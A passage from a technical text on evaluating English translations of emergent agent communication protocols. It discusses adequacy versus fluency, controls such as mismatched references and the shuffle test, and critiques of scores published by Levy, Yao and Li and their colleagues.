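Evidence about single messages is easier to collect. Four translators of a protocol with 355 messages produce 2,130 pairs of translations. Pairs from the same message are not independent, so confidence intervals should come from resampling whole messages, but 355 messages is still a reasonable sample. The evidence is also more relevant to an overseer, a person who monitors what agents do. A researcher who compares two methods cares about averages, but an overseer may need to know whether one particular message was about a clock or a tyre, and a translator that is right 80% of the time can still get that message wrong.

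### When to report a score, a range or nothing

A single average score is reasonable for a whole translator if the metric has ranked several independently built translators as people did, and if that agreement did not depend on outliers. The score still needs a confidence interval that covers the right source of variation. Kocmi and colleagues warn that the usual significance tests ignore differences between training runs. If a translator scores 41, 48 and 55 on three protocols, resampling the messages of one protocol might give an interval only two points wide. The range from 41 to 55 is a much better guide to how the method would do on the next protocol.

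For a single message, the metric score is usually too imprecise to report as a measure of quality. Suppose that human ratings of single translations have a standard deviation of 20 points and correlate with the metric at 0.3. The 95% prediction interval for a new translation's rating is then about 39 points either way without the metric score, and 37 points with it.

A more useful figure is how often translations with similar scores were right. If 40 of the rated messages had a metric score above 60, and 30 of those passed the sorting test, about 75% of such translations are right, with a 95% interval from 62% to 88%. An overseer can use that interval to decide whether to check a message with a similar score by hand.

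If low-scoring translations pass the test as often as high-scoring ones, the metric gives no information about single messages, and researchers should leave its scores out. They should also leave out the score for any message unlike those in the rated sample, such as one the agents began to send after their task changed. In both cases, it is better to show the overseer the translation with some of the inputs that triggered the message.

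## Telling an accurate translation from a fluent one

An overseer needs to see the inputs behind a message because a wrong translation can read just as well as a right one. "A giraffe stands next to a tree" is good English whether the message was about a giraffe or a bus. Judges and metrics can both score a translation higher for good English, so researchers have to check how much of a translator's score depends on the message.

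### Two scales that judges mixed up

Machine-translation researchers separated meaning from style early on. In 1966 ALPAC, a committee that advised the US government, considered the "fidelity" and "intelligibility" of translations. The US defence research agency ARPA used the terms adequacy and fluency in its evaluations in the early 1990s, and its evaluators John White, Theresa O'Connell and Francis O'Mara described their methods in 1994.

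By 2007, judges usually gave each translation two scores from 1 to 5. *Evaluating Evaluation* (Koehn, 2007) reports that more than 100 people spent 330 hours making over 81,000 judgments of various kinds for that year's WMT evaluation. *(Meta-) Evaluation of Machine Translation* (Callison-Burch, Fordyce and colleagues, 2007) found that judges hardly separated the two scales, since a translation that scored high on one usually scored high on the other. Judges agreed more with each other, and with their own earlier answers, when they ranked translations instead of scoring them.

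Clumsy English may have lowered the judges' adequacy scores. But the systems of 2007 also tended to get meaning and grammar wrong in the same translations, so even a careful judge would have given similar scores for adequacy and fluency. Telling these explanations apart requires translations that are accurate but clumsy or fluent but inaccurate, which a modern language model can easily produce.

### Accuracy against naturalness

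Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, give the two ideas formal definitions, which they call accuracy (*A*) and naturalness (*N*):

$$A = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x, y^{r}, y)\big], \qquad N = -D(Q_y, R_y)$$

- Δ is how far the meaning of the output *y* is from the source *x*, the reference *y^r* or both.
- *Q_y* is the distribution of everything the translator outputs, whatever the source was.
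- *R_y* is the distribution of ordinary text in the target language.
- *D* is a distance between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical.

Accuracy depends on how well each output matches its own source or reference, while naturalness depends only on the outputs as a collection. A translator that ignores its input and outputs random sentences from an English corpus therefore produces perfectly natural text that is useless as translation.

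Flamich and colleagues prove that the best achievable accuracy never rises as the required naturalness goes up. For a large class of distances, each equal step up in naturalness also reduces accuracy by at least as much as the step before. A translator could be perfect in both respects only if the outputs of a perfectly accurate translator were distributed exactly like ordinary English, which is very unlikely. In their example, the German sentence "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" can be translated as "My teacher is nice", which sounds natural but leaves out that the teacher is a woman, or as "My female teacher is nice", which keeps this but sounds odd.

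Accuracy and fluency can conflict more in translations of agent messages, because a protocol doesn't have to group things as English does. "A tyre, a clock or a dinner plate" is an accurate translation of "7 7 3", but nobody would write it as a caption. A translator that has learned to write like a captioner will produce something like "a bicycle tyre" instead.

Most translators of protocols are probably far from the limit, so they can still improve in accuracy and fluency at once. Their more pressing problem is that their output can become fluent without becoming accurate.

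### Which of the two a test rewards

MQM annotations let researchers score adequacy and fluency separately, by adding up the penalties for errors of meaning and for errors of language. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (Shayegh, Peter and colleagues, 2025) did this for five WMT test sets from 2023 and 2024. In 26% to 33% of system pairs, one system was more adequate and the other more fluent, so a metric that outputs a single number has to favour either adequacy or fluency when ranking them.

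The total MQM score, which WMT treats as the ground truth, agreed with the adequacy score on the ranking of 96% of the pairs and with the fluency score on 76%. Closer agreement with adequacy is expected, because the total adds the two penalties and adequacy varied more between systems, with a variance of 0.36 compared with 0.12 for fluency.

Annotators may give larger penalties for errors of meaning than for errors of fluency. To separate this effect from the choice of systems, the researchers divided the variation between systems by the variation within each system, which cancels out any difference in penalty size. The ratio averaged 38.5 for adequacy and 7.7 for fluency. The systems in these tests therefore differed much more in adequacy than in fluency, which favors metrics that are sensitive to adequacy.

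Shayegh and colleagues then built artificial systems from the existing translations. For each passage, they sorted the outputs by adequacy and assigned the best to artificial system 1, the next best to system 2, and so on. They made a second set in the same way, sorted by fluency. Together, the two sets varied about equally in both respects. The table gives the pairwise accuracy of four of the 13 metrics, with their ranks:

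| Metric | Real systems | Balanced artificial systems |
|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi XXL | 0.889 (1st) | 0.805 (7th) |
| MetricX, retrained by the researchers | 0.862 (7th) | 0.833 (3rd) |
| BLEU | 0.726 (11th) | 0.726 (10th) |
| FluencyX, which gets only the output | 0.697 (13th) | 0.676 (12th) |

CometKiwi XXL fell from first place to seventh although neither the metric nor the individual translations had changed.

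Shayegh and Kazemi (2026), in *Mind Which Bird You Favour*, object that such artificial systems are unrealistic, because sorting the outputs makes each system's quality far too even from one passage to the next. They keep the real systems and give them unequal weights instead. Their measure of balance is

$$\beta = \frac{\sigma_a^2}{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_f^2}$$

where the two variances are those of the systems' adequacy and fluency scores. It is 1 if the systems differ only in adequacy and 0 if they differ only in fluency. Before any weighting, it varies enormously between WMT's test sets:

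| Test set | Variance in adequacy | Variance in fluency | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, 2021 | 0.036 | 0.124 | 0.23 |
| English–German, 2024 | 0.448 | 0.125 | 0.78 |
| Chinese–English, 2023 | 1.574 | 0.053 | 0.97 |
| Japanese–Chinese, 2024 | 2.389 | 0.011 | 0.995 |

For any β achievable with the given systems, an algorithm finds the weights closest to equal that produce it. When the researchers varied β on the Chinese–English set, several versions of MetricX and XCOMET changed places in the ranking, even though the weighting lost no more than one system's worth of data. The ranking hardly changed on the 2024 English–German set.

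However, the balance is not the main reason such rankings are unstable. When Shayegh and Kazemi left out one system at a time, the rankings of metrics agreed with each other at a Kendall's τ of only 0.67 to 0.89, depending on the test set. Holding β fixed did not improve the agreement.

Researchers who test a metric on a protocol can calculate both variances from their own human ratings. If every translator starts from the same English language model, fluency will hardly vary, and the test will favour metrics that respond to meaning. Adding a translator that outputs lists such as "giraffe tree tall" could change that, because the test would then partly reward metrics for scoring sentences above lists.

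### Metrics that lack the evidence

A *sentinel metric* is designed to lack information needed to judge a translation properly. A team led by Stefano Perrella introduced three in 2024, each a model trained on past human ratings. One gets only the source, one only the reference and one only the translator's output. If a sentinel scores well in a test of metrics, the test may be too easy or may reward a pattern unrelated to translation quality.

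In Lavie and colleagues' 2025 results, the sentinel metric that is given only the translation scored 0.494 at the segment level, more than halfway from random ordering (about 0.404) to the best metric (0.558). COMETKiwi, which was also given the source text, scored slightly lower than the sentinel at both the segment and the system level.

The sentinel had done even better on the 2024 English–German data. DiIanni and Deutsch rank it sixth by accuracy with ties, scoring 0.517 against the best metric's 0.542.

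One reason is that bad translations often contain visible faults, such as broken grammar or words in the wrong language. Shayegh and colleagues' results for FluencyX, which is also given only the output, fit this explanation. When the more adequate of two systems was also the more fluent, FluencyX ranked the pair correctly 84% of the time, compared with 74% for BLEU. When one system was more adequate and the other more fluent, FluencyX ranked the more adequate one higher only 22% of the time, compared with 71% for BLEU.

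One can easily make a sentinel for a protocol by asking a language model to rate the English without giving it the message, the references or the pictures. One then measures the sentinel's agreement with the human ratings in the same way as for the real metrics. A metric that agrees with people no better than the sentinel does may be measuring little besides the quality of the English.

Metrics that are given the source text can still overrate fluent translations. For the 2025 round, a team led by Tan built a challenge set called CoDrift, with 3,326 items in three language pairs. A language model wrote translations that begin faithfully and then drift into fluent but irrelevant text. The team varied how long the irrelevant part was and how close it stayed to the topic. According to Lavie and colleagues, reference-free metrics such as COMETKiwi and MetricX often gave these translations high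 scores. MetricX's training included wholly unrelated translations, but this evidently did not prepare it well enough for partly unrelated ones.

### Why good English means less for a protocol

Older translation systems had to learn English from translated text, so their inaccurate translations often read badly. A translator of agent messages may have learned English before it processed any messages, as the one built by Levy and colleagues did. Such a model can produce a well-formed caption even when it gets no information from the message.

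Readers can't tell from the English alone whether a translation is accurate. Paradise, Gruber and Kalai (2025), in *On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators*, illustrate this with three English translations of a text in Santali, an Indian language. One is about a religion, one about a railway line and one about children and wild animals. All three are detailed and plausible, and a reader who knows no Santali can't tell which is real.

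Captions also resemble one another, so even a caption for the wrong picture gets some credit. If the reference is again "a giraffe stands next to a tall tree" and a translator outputs "a man stands next to a car", five of the seven words match, as do three of the six word pairs, two of the five triples and one of the four sequences of four words. With the brevity penalty, the BLEU score is 0.38, whereas the accurate paraphrase "one giraffe standing beside an enormous tree" scored zero.

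### Mismatched pairs

The most useful control is to score translations against the references of other messages:

1. Translate every message in the test set, and score each translation against its own references. The average is the true-pair score.
2. Give each translation the references of another message, chosen at random, and score it again with the same metric and settings. If a message occurs several times in the test set, do not swap references between its copies.
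3. Repeat step 2 about 1,000 times. The average is the mismatched score, and the share of repetitions that reach the true-pair score is a *p* value.
4. Report both scores and the difference between them.

The control works because shuffling breaks only the link between each output and its message, leaving the collection of English outputs exactly the same. Naturalness, as Flamich and colleagues define it, therefore doesn't change.

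Suppose that two translators of the same protocol get these scores, out of 100:

| | True pairs | Mismatched pairs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translator C | 9.0 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Translator D | 7.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 |

C keeps 94% of its score when it is scored against the wrong references, probably because it writes stock captions that overlap with most of them. D loses more than two thirds of its score in the same test, so its English must contain something specific to its messages. Reporting only the scores on true pairs would make C look better than D.

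One can express this as a matching task. Someone gets a translation and two references, one of which belongs to the same message, and picks the one with the higher score. If single scores vary independently around the averages in the table, with a standard deviation of 5, the chance of picking correctly is

$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{difference}}{5\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

This gives 53% for C and 76% for D, compared with 50% for guessing. With 355 messages and one mismatched reference for each, the standard error of the difference is about 0.38. C's difference is 1.3 standard errors from zero and D's is 13, so C may convey nothing.

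The choice of mismatched references determines what the control can detect. A translator that can tell animals from vehicles but not giraffes from zebras will do well when the mismatches are random. It might score 9.0 with the true references, 5.0 with random ones, and 8.8 with references for other animals. Researchers should therefore also run the control with mismatches drawn from the same kind of input, especially if the agents had to tell similar things apart.

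A large difference does not prove that the references are right. If all ten meanings are equally common, translators A and B would both match about 10% of mismatched references, so B, which repeated the guessers' mistakes, would still rank above A, the better translator. This control cannot expose B's wrong answers, because they depend on the message, but the sorting test can.

### Captions without the message

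A blind captioner shows how well a translator could score without receiving any message. To build one, researchers take the translator's language model and training captions, replace every message with the same placeholder, and train as usual. An easier version finds the single sentence that scores best on the training references and outputs it every time.

A blind captioner often gives a higher baseline than mismatched pairs, because it can aim for whatever suits the average picture. If it scored 8.0 in the example above, it would beat D, even though only D's English can depend on the messages. In the mismatched-pair control, a captioner that always outputs the same sentence has an expected difference of zero. If a blind captioner beats a translator like D, that is mainly evidence against the metric, which apparently gives higher scores to safe phrases than to specific information.

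### Permuted symbols

Researchers can also alter the messages, translate them, and score the results against the original references. They can shuffle the symbols within each message, so that "22 2 0" becomes "0 22 2", or swap symbols throughout the protocol, so that every 22 becomes a 7 and every 7 a 22. If the score hardly changes after the symbols are swapped, the translator made little use of which symbols appeared. If it hardly changes after they are shuffled, either the translator does not use their order or order has no meaning in the protocol.

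*The Grammar of Emergent Languages* (2020) used similar controls for a different purpose. It applied the same measures of structure to agents' languages, shuffled messages and random messages, to see how much structure would appear by chance.

A falling score is harder to interpret, because "0 22 2" may be unlike any message the translator has processed, and unfamiliar input alone can make its output worse. Replacing each message with another real message from the protocol avoids this problem. If the translator handles each message separately and always translates it the same way, this replacement is equivalent to pairing the translations with the wrong references.

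### Planted errors

Planted errors test the metric instead of the translator. One starts with a good translation and makes two altered copies:

1. In the first copy, change one element of the meaning. "A giraffe stands next to a tree" becomes "a zebra stands next to a tree", or gains "and a mouse" at the end.
2. In the second copy, change about as many words without changing the meaning, for example by replacing "stands next to" with "is beside".
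3. Score both copies against the original references.
4. Count how often the copy with the error gets the lower score.

The harmless copy is necessary because almost any change lowers a string-overlap score. A metric that scores the harmless copy above the copy with the planted error only half the time cannot distinguish an error from a paraphrase. Under the use standard, people should first confirm with the sorting test that the planted error leads readers to the wrong inputs.

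In a related test on emotional text, Saadany and Orăsan (2021, *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore*) compared how three metrics scored meaningless translations with how they scored translations that were good except for one critical error that distorted the sentiment. They concluded that the metrics needed adjustment to detect such errors reliably. The CoDrift results suggest that a metric may detect a wrong noun but miss an invented addition, so it makes sense to plant several types of error when testing metrics on agent messages.

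### The shuffle test

All of these controls except permuted symbols and blind captions can be run on existing translations, but they all need references. Paradise and colleagues propose a test that needs none, for a translator of whale communication or any other source that nobody can read. It checks whether the translated parts of a conversation make more sense in their original order than in a different one.

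The idea depends on coherence. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2022), in *A Theory of Unsupervised Translation Motivated by Understanding Animal Communication*, give an example with two invented whale conversations. In one, the speaker has just come back from the reef, and in the other, from the ocean basin. The language model GPT-3 assigned the two openings about equal probability. Adding the same sentence about sea turtles at the reef to both conversations made the reef version about 10,000 times as probable as the other.

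The shuffle test has four steps:

1. Divide the source into segments, such as the turns of a conversation.
2. Translate each segment separately, without giving the translator the others.
3. Show a judge the translated segments in the original order and in a random order, and ask which reads more coherently.
4. Repeat this with other random orders. The score is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks the original.

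A translator that invents unrelated text for each segment should score about 0.5, however good its English is. Translating the segments separately is essential, because a language model given the whole conversation could invent a coherent story.

Paradise and colleagues tested the method on languages for which they had references. They took ten Wikipedia articles in each of ten languages with little available text, and used the first six paragraphs of each article. Fifteen OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5, translated the paragraphs one at a time. GPT-5, as the judge, then compared the translated paragraphs in their original order with ten random orders, twice each, with the two options swapped to cancel any preference for the first. On untranslated English articles, GPT-5 had picked the right order 96% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-3.5.

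The researchers also had GPT-5 invent ten languages that were meant to be very unlike human ones, each with a fictional culture and ten texts with English references. For these, the segments were sentences, and the translators got a description of the language in their prompt. In both experiments, GPT-4 scored every translation from 0 to 100 against an English reference. The shuffle scores correlated with these scores as follows:

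| | Wikipedia languages | Invented languages |
|---|---|---|
| Averages per translator | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Averages per source language | 0.86 | 0.94 |

For single Wikipedia articles, the correlation was only 0.54, so the test seems much better at comparing translators than at judging one text. The noise came partly from the references, since the English articles were not direct translations of the others, and partly from using only ten random orders. The high correlation per translator is also less impressive than it looks, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 differ so much in ability that many measures would rank them correctly. The test was also compared with another language model's scores, not human ratings.

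A translator can also pass by conveying very little. Paradise and colleagues point out that if every segment began with a rising number, a translator that got only the numbers right could score perfectly. An agent protocol might well include such numbers, for example as a step counter. A researcher would probably notice this by reading the translations, and could remove the numbers and rerun the test.

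The opposite error is more serious for referential games. A perfect translator scores 0.5 if the order of the source has no meaning, and in a one-shot game the order has none, because each target is drawn independently at random. "A giraffe", "a bus" and "a pizza" are equally coherent in any order, so a perfect translator would get the same score as one that invents every caption. Combining several rounds does not help, because the rounds are unrelated.

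The test needs a protocol in which later messages depend on earlier ones, as they might in the game with two cars at an intersection. "I am approaching", "I am crossing" and "I have left" have a natural order, and a translator that mixed them up would lose points. Even there, the test can fail to recognize a good translation if the messages are repetitive. Paradise and colleagues give the example of cows that keep calling "I'm here. Where are you?", where the calls can be shuffled without loss.

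Before using the test on such a game, researchers can have a program describe the true state at each turn in plain English and give those descriptions to the judge. If the judge cannot find the right order from these descriptions, a score near 0.5 is not evidence against the translator.

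## Three published protocol scores, checked step by step

Levy and colleagues, Yao and colleagues and Li and colleagues have each published a score for English text derived from agent messages. None of the three teams had people rate that English for adequacy, so nobody has tested their metrics against human judgment on this material. What each score supports therefore depends on what the researchers compared:

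| Study | Scored text | Reference | What the score supports | Main missing check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy and colleagues | English from a translator trained without pairs | Five existing captions of the photograph, best match counts | Trained agents' messages lead to more caption-like English than untrained agents' messages do | Mismatched pairs |
| Yao and colleagues | English from a translator trained briefly on pairs | The photograph's caption | Some protocols will help a language model learn Romanian or Hebrew more than others | Human ratings of the English |
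| Li and colleagues | The closest sentence in a set written by GPT-4 | GPT-4's message in the same situation | The agents' vectors end up near the sentences that training pulled them towards | Mismatched pairs, and a check of the facts in each sentence |

### Four games and their BLEU scores

The agents of Levy and colleagues send six symbols from a vocabulary of 64, and the receiver picks the target from ten photographs. The researchers varied only the nine distractors. If the target is a giraffe, the distractors are:

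- any photographs at all in the *random* game,
- other giraffes in the *category* game,
- other animals, such as cows, in the *supercategory* game,
- photographs from nine different categories, none of them giraffes, in the *inter-category* game.

They trained five protocols per game and report translation scores for three of them, as averages with standard errors. The last two columns are comparisons, one with untrained agents that send arbitrary messages and one with Chinese captions of the same kind of photograph:

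| Metric | Random | Category | Supercategory | Inter-category | Untrained agents | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 6.85 ± 0.34 | 7.41 ± 0.47 | 6.08 ± 0.31 | 9.21 ± 0.45 | 0.071 | 5.65 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.352 ± 0.003 | 0.361 ± 0.001 | 0.343 ± 0.006 | 0.370 ± 0.002 | 0.173 | 0.356 |
| METEOR | 0.289 ± 0.06 | 0.295 ± 0.06 | 0.276 ± 0.06 | 0.310 ± 0.07 | 0.115 | 0.234 |
| BERTScore | 0.729 ± 0.001 | 0.734 ± 0.001 | 0.730 ± 0.001 | 0.730 ± 0.001 | 0.543 | 0.74 |
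| CLIP | 0.183 ± 0.020 | 0.180 ± 0.018 | 0.176 ± 0.019 | 0.191 ± 0.019 | 0.151 | – |

METEOR is a word-overlap metric that also counts synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches. The CLIP scores are cosine similarities without the factor of 2.5 used in CLIPScore.

To find out which BLEU differences are larger than chance, one divides each gap by its own standard error:

$$\frac{\text{BLEU}_1 - \text{BLEU}_2}{\sqrt{SE_1^2 + SE_2^2}}$$

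| Games | Gap in BLEU | Standard error of the gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inter-category and supercategory | 3.13 | 0.55 | 5.7 |
| Inter-category and random | 2.36 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| Inter-category and category | 1.80 | 0.65 | 2.8 |
| Category and supercategory | 1.33 | 0.56 | 2.4 |
| Random and supercategory | 0.77 | 0.46 | 1.7 |
| Category and random | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.0 |

With only three protocols per game, a gap must be at least about 2.8 standard errors, instead of 2, to be significant at the usual 5% level. The largest gap, from 6.08 to 9.21, is nearly six standard errors and very unlikely to be chance. Levy and colleagues write that the category game's translations score significantly above those of the supercategory and random games, but gaps of 2.4 and about 1.0 standard errors don't support this. Chance alone would often produce a gap as large as the one between the category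 and random games.

The other metrics only partly confirm BLEU's ranking. ROUGE-L puts the four games in the same order, but it largely counts the same shared words in the same captions. BERTScore ranks the category game first and ties the inter-category and supercategory games, which are furthest apart in BLEU. With METEOR and CLIP, every gap between games is smaller than one standard error. METEOR's standard errors are strangely large, at about 20% of the score, while ROUGE-L's are below 2%. Since the overlap metrics correlate strongly with one another, the researchers may have calculated the two sets of errors differently.

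Even a real difference in BLEU may not mean that one protocol is easier to translate. In the inter-category game, naming the kind of object is usually enough to find the target, and captions usually name it. In the category game, naming the object doesn't help, and Levy and colleagues suggest that agents there may rely on low-level features such as camera angle, background and object size. If so, a faithful translation might be "large, seen from the left", which would score close to zero against a caption. Their translator instead produced sentences such as "A herd of sheep grazing on a lush green field". Either the messages convey the animal although the game doesn't reward it, or the translator added the animal, and a match with the caption raises the BLEU score in both cases.

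### Why untrained agents are a weak control

Untrained agents score 0.071, and Levy and colleagues take the difference between this and the trained agents' score as evidence that trained agents form meaningful messages. The comparison does show that training matters, but it changes both the messages and the English, so the low score could come from either. The 0.071 therefore looks like a baseline for English without any meaning but may not be one.

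Another of the paper's measures suggests that the English was much worse for untrained agents. The share of word sequences in the translations that do not occur in the training text was between 57% and 70% for trained agents and 100% for untrained agents. Apparently the translator did not produce ordinary captions from the untrained agents' arbitrary messages at all. A random caption would score higher than these translations, and counting only the best match among five references would raise its score further, since even a wrong caption gets five chances to match.

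A mismatched-pair control avoids this problem because it leaves the English unchanged. Its result could also change the comparison between games. If the inter-category translations scored 6 against the captions of other photographs and the supercategory translations scored 3, most of the BLEU gap would come from the style of the English. Nobody can tell from the published scores whether it does.

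CLIP is the only metric on which Levy and colleagues score both human captions and untrained agents. Human captions score 0.29. The inter-category translations score 0.191, which is 29% of the way from the untrained agents' score to the human captions' score, and the supercategory translations score 0.176, which is 18% of the way. The researchers call these scores acceptable because CLIP tends to give low scores for complex photographs. That explains why human captions don't score higher, but it doesn't explain why the translations score so far below them.

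### Zebras that became elephants

The Chinese captions are a useful comparison because people can read them. Levy and colleagues trained the same system on 30,000 Chinese captions and a separate collection of English ones, again without paired translations. Its BLEU score was 5.65, lower than for any of the agent games. Levy and colleagues say the similar scores make them more confident in using the method on agent messages.

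One of the two Chinese examples in the paper says that two zebras are strolling on a grassy plain. The system translates it as "A herd of elephants walking across a lush green field," which gets the landscape and the walking right but the animal and the number wrong. The other describes a tennis player bending down to return a ball, which the system translates as a man standing on a court with a racquet. So in the one case where we can read the source, a system with a BLEU score of about 6 can produce fluent English that gets the main object wrong. A similar score for agent messages therefore gives little reassurance that the translations are accurate.

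The metrics also give conflicting rankings of the Chinese and agent-message translations. The Chinese translations score below those from all four games on BLEU but above them on BERTScore. Bilingual raters could have settled which were better. They could also have measured how often a translation with a given BLEU score names the right objects. That would be the best available evidence about how the same metric and translator perform on agent messages, though still indirect, because Chinese captions describe pictures as English ones do and agent messages may not.

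Studies of human languages have better reference translations, even when the translator learns without paired sentences. In *Learning to translate by learning to communicate*, Downey, Zhou and colleagues (2022) had a multilingual model play a referential game in human languages to improve its translations. They tested it on real parallel texts using BLEU and COMET. Their best system scored 11.9 BLEU from Chinese to English and 5.9 from Nepali to English. The Nepali translations scored −0.27 on COMET, where zero stands for average quality. Neither BLEU score is directly comparable with the 5.65 for captions, because the texts and scoring methods differ. But Downey and colleagues compare each output with a translation of the same sentence, and anyone who knows Nepali can check the result.

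### Correlations, concepts and chosen examples

Across single translations, BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L correlated with one another at 0.72 but at only 0.26 with the CLIP score, which measures how well the text fits the photograph. Squaring 0.26 gives 0.07, so the overlap scores account for about 7% of the variation in the CLIP score. Levy and colleagues attribute the weak relation to the many ways of describing one picture, which is reasonable, and both kinds of score are also noisy for single captions. Still, the agreement among the three overlap metrics adds little evidence, because they count mostly the same words.

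Levy and colleagues found a near-zero correlation between the translation scores of different training runs. This is some evidence against the simplest way to cheat, outputting one stock caption every time, because if every translator did that, the same photographs would score high in every run. But good translators should also produce a positive correlation, since some photographs should be easier than others for all of them, for example because their five captions are similar. The near-zero value therefore suggests that much of each individual score is noise.

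In an appendix, they report a test that comes closer to the use standard. They took photographs with only one labelled concept and played the inter-category game. For each message, they predicted the most frequent concept among its photographs, which gave an F1 score of 0.643 across 12 broad groups such as animals or vehicles. One group made up more than half of the photographs for 67% of the messages, and more than 90% of the photographs for 23% of the messages.

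These figures suggest that many messages convey a broad kind of object. They are weaker evidence for rare messages, because a message sent for only one photograph always has 100% of its photographs in one group. Even if a message covered three photographs drawn at random from 12 equally common groups, one group would have a majority 24% of the time. The test should therefore use photographs that did not help to choose the prediction, and report the result for shuffled messages. The test also doesn't check the translator's output, so a message can reliably mean "animal" even when its English translation is "bus".

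For each game, Levy and colleagues print translations chosen from the 1,000 with the highest BLEU scores. Some still get the main object wrong. One reads "A child sitting on a bed with a stuffed animal", where the caption is "A dog laying on a bed with a stuffed animal". Without the full stops, the precisions are 8/10, 6/9, 5/8 and 4/7, so the BLEU score against this caption is 66 out of 100. Examples from the top of the list cannot show how good a typical translation is. A random sample of 50 would be more informative, preferably shown with other photographs that triggered the same message. These would be easy to find, because between 93% and 99% of the test messages had already occurred in training.

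### From English back to messages

The same system also translates captions into messages, and the BLEU scores look much better in this direction, averaging 39.3 for the category game and 14.6 for the supercategory game. Levy and colleagues see this as support for the idea that simple, practical protocols are easier to translate.

However, messages in the category game are very repetitive. Two of the printed examples, without their end markers, are:

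| Message | English translation |
|---|---|
| 44 53 53 53 53 53 | "Two men are playing a video game together." |
| 55 53 53 53 53 53 | "A herd of sheep grazing on a lush green field." |

If the system output the first message where the second was correct, the precisions would be 5/6, 4/5, 3/4 and 2/3. Their product is 1/3, which gives a BLEU score of 76. A translation that confused two men with a herd of sheep would score nearly twice the average for this game. A high score may reflect little more than the symbol 53 appearing everywhere, and scoring against mismatched messages would show how much of the score comes from that. The difference between the two games is also uncertain, because their standard errors are 6.5 and 11.9, which makes the 24.8-point gap only 1.8 times its standard error.

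For future work, Levy and colleagues suggest translating messages into English and back, then having the receiver judge how much of the original is preserved. However, as with any round-trip translation, the system could recover the original message even if the English is wrong.

### A translation score that predicts something else

Yao and colleagues instead used translation to find out which protocols are useful for pretraining language models. They trained a language model on a large collection of generated agent messages, then on a small amount of text in a human language. Pretraining on 2 million symbols of agent messages lowered the model's perplexity by 24.6% on average across ten languages. *Perplexity* measures how badly a model predicts the next word, so lower is better.

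Running this for every protocol is expensive, so they looked for a cheaper predictor. For this they used the ROUGE-L score of their translator, which they trained only briefly on 50,000 pairs of messages and captions, so that protocols closer to English would have an advantage. To test this predictor, they used five settings for vocabulary size and message length, trained four pairs of agents in each, and saved every pair at ten stages. This gave 200 checkpoints from 20 runs. The correlations with later language-modelling performance were:

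| Predictor | Romanian | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Translation score (ROUGE-L) | 0.757 | 0.829 |
| Accuracy in the game | 0.672 | 0.737 |
| Topographic similarity | 0.030 | 0.003 |

Many earlier studies relied on *topographic similarity*, which measures whether similar pictures get similar messages. The translation score is clearly better at predicting how useful a protocol is for training language models.

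But the messages do not have to be meaningful to be useful in this way. Yao and colleagues point out that practising on strings of balanced brackets also lowers perplexity, although brackets mean nothing. Their other experiments make the same point with agent messages:

| Practice material | Perplexity, Romanian | Perplexity, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Messages about photographs | 198 | 375 |
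| The same messages with their symbols shuffled | 211 | 383 |
| Messages about random noise | – | 388 |

The last row comes from agents that trained on random vectors instead of photographs. Only one of three such runs learned the game, and 388 is its result. Its messages described nothing that a caption could express, yet they provided 82% of the benefit in Hebrew. The difference between 375 and 388 is also smaller than the standard deviation between runs, which was 14. A translation score that predicts language-modelling performance may therefore reflect the statistical structure of the messages and not their meaning. The 0.829 validates ROUGE-L as a predictor of transfer but is not evidence that the translator's English is faithful.

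The figure is also less certain than 200 data points suggest, because checkpoints from the same run are not independent. With 200 independent points, the 95% interval around 0.829 would run from 0.78 to 0.87. With 20, it would run from 0.61 to 0.93, which includes the 0.737 for game accuracy. The right width is somewhere between these. Checkpoints from the start of training may also raise the correlation a lot. Yao and colleagues note that these have very low translation scores and worse, more variable language-modelling results. Leaving them out would show whether the score can also rank protocols that have finished developing. It failed to do so in one comparison after 1,000 training steps, where protocols with a vocabulary limit of 4,035 had higher translation scores than those with a limit of 10,000 but were worse practice material. For message length, the translation score gave the right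 order.

Another of their experiments would be a better starting point for testing meaning. They trained an image-captioning model on agent messages before training it on real captions, which raised its score on CIDEr, a captioning metric, from 60.9 to 62.5. Starting with shuffled messages instead lowered the score to 59.2, and starting with brackets lowered it to 59.5. The messages apparently had to fit the pictures to help. Checking whether translation scores predict this benefit would come closer to validating them for adequacy, although a gain of only 1.6 points makes it hard to distinguish one protocol from another.

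Yao and colleagues deliberately avoid interpreting messages by hand, but they tentatively suggest a few patterns in 12 printed examples, such as that messages about vehicles might begin with 2340. Two of the three aeroplane pictures fit. The message for the third, which shows an aeroplane and a truck next to a building, begins with 1777. A sorting test would check the pattern in the same way, but with more examples.

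### References written by GPT-4

Li and colleagues' references are messages that GPT-4 wrote while playing the same games as the agents. In one game, three predators search for prey on a small grid. In another, a team of three finds and defuses bombs in five rooms. A program described each situation in English, and GPT-4 chose an action and wrote a message to its teammates. This produced between 1,893 and 2,550 examples per task, each linking a situation and an action to a message.

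The agents send vectors of 256 numbers. Li and colleagues convert each GPT-4 sentence into a vector of the same size and, during training, reward the agents for sending vectors close to it. The scoring then works as follows:

1. An agent in some situation sends a vector.
2. The translator looks up the GPT-4 sentence with the most similar vector. That sentence is the translation.
3. The reference is the sentence that GPT-4 wrote in the same situation.
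4. BLEU compares the two sentences, and a separate score gives the cosine between the agent's vector and the reference's.

BLEU was 0.45 for predators that can see only their own square, 0.52 for predators that see a little further, and 0.42 for the bomb team. The cosines were between 0.79 and 0.82. Li and colleagues' table lists these numbers as gains over methods without training on language, but they did not calculate those methods' scores because they expected them to be at chance. The chance-level scores are therefore unknown.

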